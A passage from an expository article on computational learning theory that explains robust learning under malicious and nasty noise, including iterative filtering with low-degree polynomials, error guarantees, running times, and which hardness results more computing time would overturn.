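Blanc and colleagues also found that the gap is small for a common type of learner, one that discards contradictory pairs (two copies of one input with opposite labels). Against such a learner, a malicious adversary can delete an honest example by adding its contradiction, then use a second corrupt example to insert any example it chooses. Two malicious replacements can therefore achieve the same effect as one nasty replacement, and any such learner that withstands malicious noise at rate η yields one that withstands nasty noise at any rate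 below η/2. The factor of 2 can't be improved if one-way functions exist. The learner that reads the key is not of this type, because it uses contradictions as evidence that a block is disputed.

### Filtering out the corrupt examples

Many natural classes have no such gap when the input distribution is known. A standard method for label noise codes the labels as +1 and −1, fits a low-degree polynomial to them, and classifies each input by comparing the polynomial's value with a threshold. It works for every class whose functions are close to low-degree polynomials on average. But if the adversary can also change inputs, a single example far from the rest can ruin the fit, because polynomials become very large far from the origin.

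Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solved this by cleaning the data first. Their algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the sample is much larger than its average under the known clean distribution. It removes the examples on which that polynomial is largest, and repeats until no such polynomial is left. For example, if the clean inputs follow a standard bell curve, x² should average 1, but it averages about 101 if 1% of the inputs are contaminated and equal 100. Removing every input with x² above 25 deletes all the contaminated inputs and only about one clean input in 1.7 million.

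The fit works even though the filter misses some corrupt examples. Let p* be a polynomial close to the true function. Since the true function only takes the values +1 and −1, p*² is close to 1 on average, and the filter keeps this true on the remaining sample. Therefore, only a few of the remaining examples can have large values of p*, and each of the others can distort the fit no more than a mislabelled example would.

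Learners can reach error 2η + ε under nasty noise for every class with low-degree approximations, on many input distributions, including Gaussian inputs and uniform bits. For a fixed ε, the running times match the best known ones for label noise alone. For example, learning intersections of k halfspaces on Gaussian inputs takes d^O(log k) time under either kind of noise. Researchers had widely believed that low-degree approximations protect only against label noise.

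Klivans and colleagues also let the adversary add as many examples as there are clean ones, or more. Suppose there are 1,000 clean and 1,000 added examples, and the best function in the class errs on 100 of the 2,000. The learner can't tell which half is clean, so it can only guarantee an error of about 100/1,000, or 10%, plus ε. This guarantee requires a stronger kind of approximation, in which two polynomials enclose the function from above and below. Without it, the learner can need far more examples. Monotone functions of d bits, whose value never drops when a 0 changes to a 1, have low-degree approximations that give a running time of about 2^√d when the adversary replaces a small share of the examples. When the adversary can double the sample, learning them takes a number of examples exponential in d.

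Klivans and colleagues showed in September 2026 that, for the same classes and input distributions, a learner can reach η + ε efficiently without a subroutine for finding the function with the fewest mistakes. Their algorithm replaces the search in Blanc's method with a sequence of rounds. Each round takes a weighted majority vote of the candidate functions, then moves weight towards candidates on which that vote errs more than the observed corruption could explain. The final rule picks one of the votes at random. For a single halfspace, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100, so the algorithm is impractical even though its running time is polynomial in d. A substantially smaller exponent on uniform bits would give a faster algorithm for noisy parity than the one by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

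Shorter running times are possible if the learner accepts a larger error. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first algorithm for halfspaces on uniform bits whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, even under nasty noise. Its error bound is of order η^(1/25) + ε, so the guarantee has the form f(η) + ε, not αη + ε. Ignoring constants, a contamination level of one in a million gives a bound of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.5 error of random guessing, though they think the exponent can be improved. For bell-curve inputs and label noise, Daniely showed in 2015 that a polynomial-time learner can reach an error of (1 + μ) · opt + ε for any constant μ > 0.

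These results are consistent with the hard cases. Parities over many bits and pseudorandom functions have no low-degree approximations, even on uniform inputs. Tiegel's strongest result allows any input distribution, and the filter can't be used there because it requires information about what clean inputs look like.

### What more computing time would recover

In each of these hard cases, the contaminated sample still contains the answer.

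| Class and contamination | What the learner fails to find | Does unlimited computing time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Parities, random label noise | The hidden positions | Yes, by trying all 2ⁿ parities |
| Halfspaces, a few wrong labels | The secret direction | Yes, by finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes |
| Pseudorandom functions with a key side, nasty noise | The key | Yes, by testing every key on the value side |
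| Q_g, identifying point removed | The set of numbers | No, because infinitely many sets fit the sample equally well |

The class with the key side and Q_g both put the decisive information into a few examples, so an adversary who can choose what to remove can defeat the learner by removing very little. In the first class, the value side holds a second, scrambled copy of the key, which a learner can recover by search given enough computing time. The draws from Q_g that survive the removal contain no second copy of the index i. If the sets are limited to a finite range, a learner can make up for the missing point with more data, but not with more computing time on the same data.

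The results in the first three rows also depend on unproven assumptions. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the function with the fewest mistakes in each of these classes, and contamination would no longer prevent efficient learning. The theorem about Q_g does not depend on any computational assumption, so no new algorithm could refute it.
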